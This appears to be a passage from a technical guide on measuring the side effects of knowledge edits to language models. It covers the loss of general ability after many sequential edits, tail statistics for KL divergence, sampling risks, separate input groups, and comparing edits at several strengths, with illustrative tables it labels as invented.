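One version of the method updates the previous result after every edit instead of recalculating from the original weights. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, but in 32-bit arithmetic rounding errors built up with repeated updating, and the success rate after 10,000 edits was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for recalculating.

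Other researchers report the same decline, but after different numbers of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) found that most general abilities dropped sharply after 5,000 edits with earlier methods, and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that LLaMA3-8B's general abilities fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the decline to repeated edits gradually disrupting the directions with the largest singular values. In tests with up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved much more of the models' general ability. Because the point at which abilities decline varies so much, anyone planning a series of edits should repeat the off-target tests at intervals.

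### Why an average can hide the damage

Suppose an investigator measures an edit's side effects on 100,000 tokens and finds a mean KL divergence of 0.001 nats. The table shows two edits that would give this result.

| Measure | Edit A: 0.001 nats on every token | Edit B: 1 nat on 100 tokens, zero elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 99th percentile | 0.001 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
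| Maximum | 0.001 | 1 |
| Tokens above 0.1 nats | 0 | 100 |

Edit A can't move more than 2.2 percentage points of probability at any token. Edit B could cut the probability of a right answer from 90% to about 24% at each of the 100 tokens. The 99th percentile is even more misleading than the mean, since it makes edit B look safer than edit A.

Tail values, such as the mean of the worst 0.1%, reveal this kind of damage. The maximum does too, but it depends on a single token and tends to rise with sample size. Harmless noise also produces tail values, so the investigator should calculate the same value for reruns of the unedited model and for control edits.

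It also helps to read the texts in the tail. If most of the affected tokens are in Italian, for example, the investigator has found an off-target group that nobody thought to test, and can then measure the edit's effect on new Italian text.

A small sample can easily miss rare damage. Suppose an edit affects 100 of 100,000 tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected ones. Sampling whole texts is riskier because side effects tend to cluster. If the 100,000 tokens come from 200 texts of equal length and only two of those texts contain affected tokens, a random sample of 20 texts has an 81% chance of missing both, even though it contains 10,000 tokens.

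### Separate groups of inputs

Tail values show how bad the worst cases are, while separate groups help to explain them. For the emoticon edit, an investigator could report these groups separately:

| Group | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Emoticons from an independent list | Whether the edit works on all emoticons |
| Colons and equals signs in code, times and lists | Whether the edit responds to the character instead of the emoticon |
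| Text that follows an emoticon | Whether later layers carry the change forward |
| Random text without emoticons | Whether there are effects that nobody expected |

The investigator should collect enough examples from each small group separately, because a random sample of ordinary text may contain hardly any. They should also report the result for the worst group. An average over groups would have hidden the damage to Italian in the German experiment.

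### Intended effect against side effects

Off-target results mean little without the on-target result, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects. Strengthening an edit usually increases both its intended effect and its side effects, so comparing two edits requires measuring both effects at several strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore varied α for the manual edit and the size of the penalty for the LoRA adapters, and plotted the probability of "o" against the off-target KL divergence. The next table shows the same kind of comparison for two edits, using invented figures.

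| Probability of the intended word | Edit C: mean KL of worst 0.1% (nats) | Edit D: mean KL of worst 0.1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Edit C is more specific if 80% is enough, but edit D is more specific at 95%. An investigator who tested C only at 80% and D only at 95% would measure 0.06 for C and 0.15 for D and conclude that C was the more specific edit, although the difference comes from testing them at different strengths.

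A curve like this also helps to choose the strength of an edit. The investigator sets a tolerance for each off-target group, finds the strongest edit that stays within all of them, and then measures that edit again on new inputs. If no strength achieves the intended effect within the tolerances, the direction is unsuitable for that purpose, even if it looks specific at small steps.
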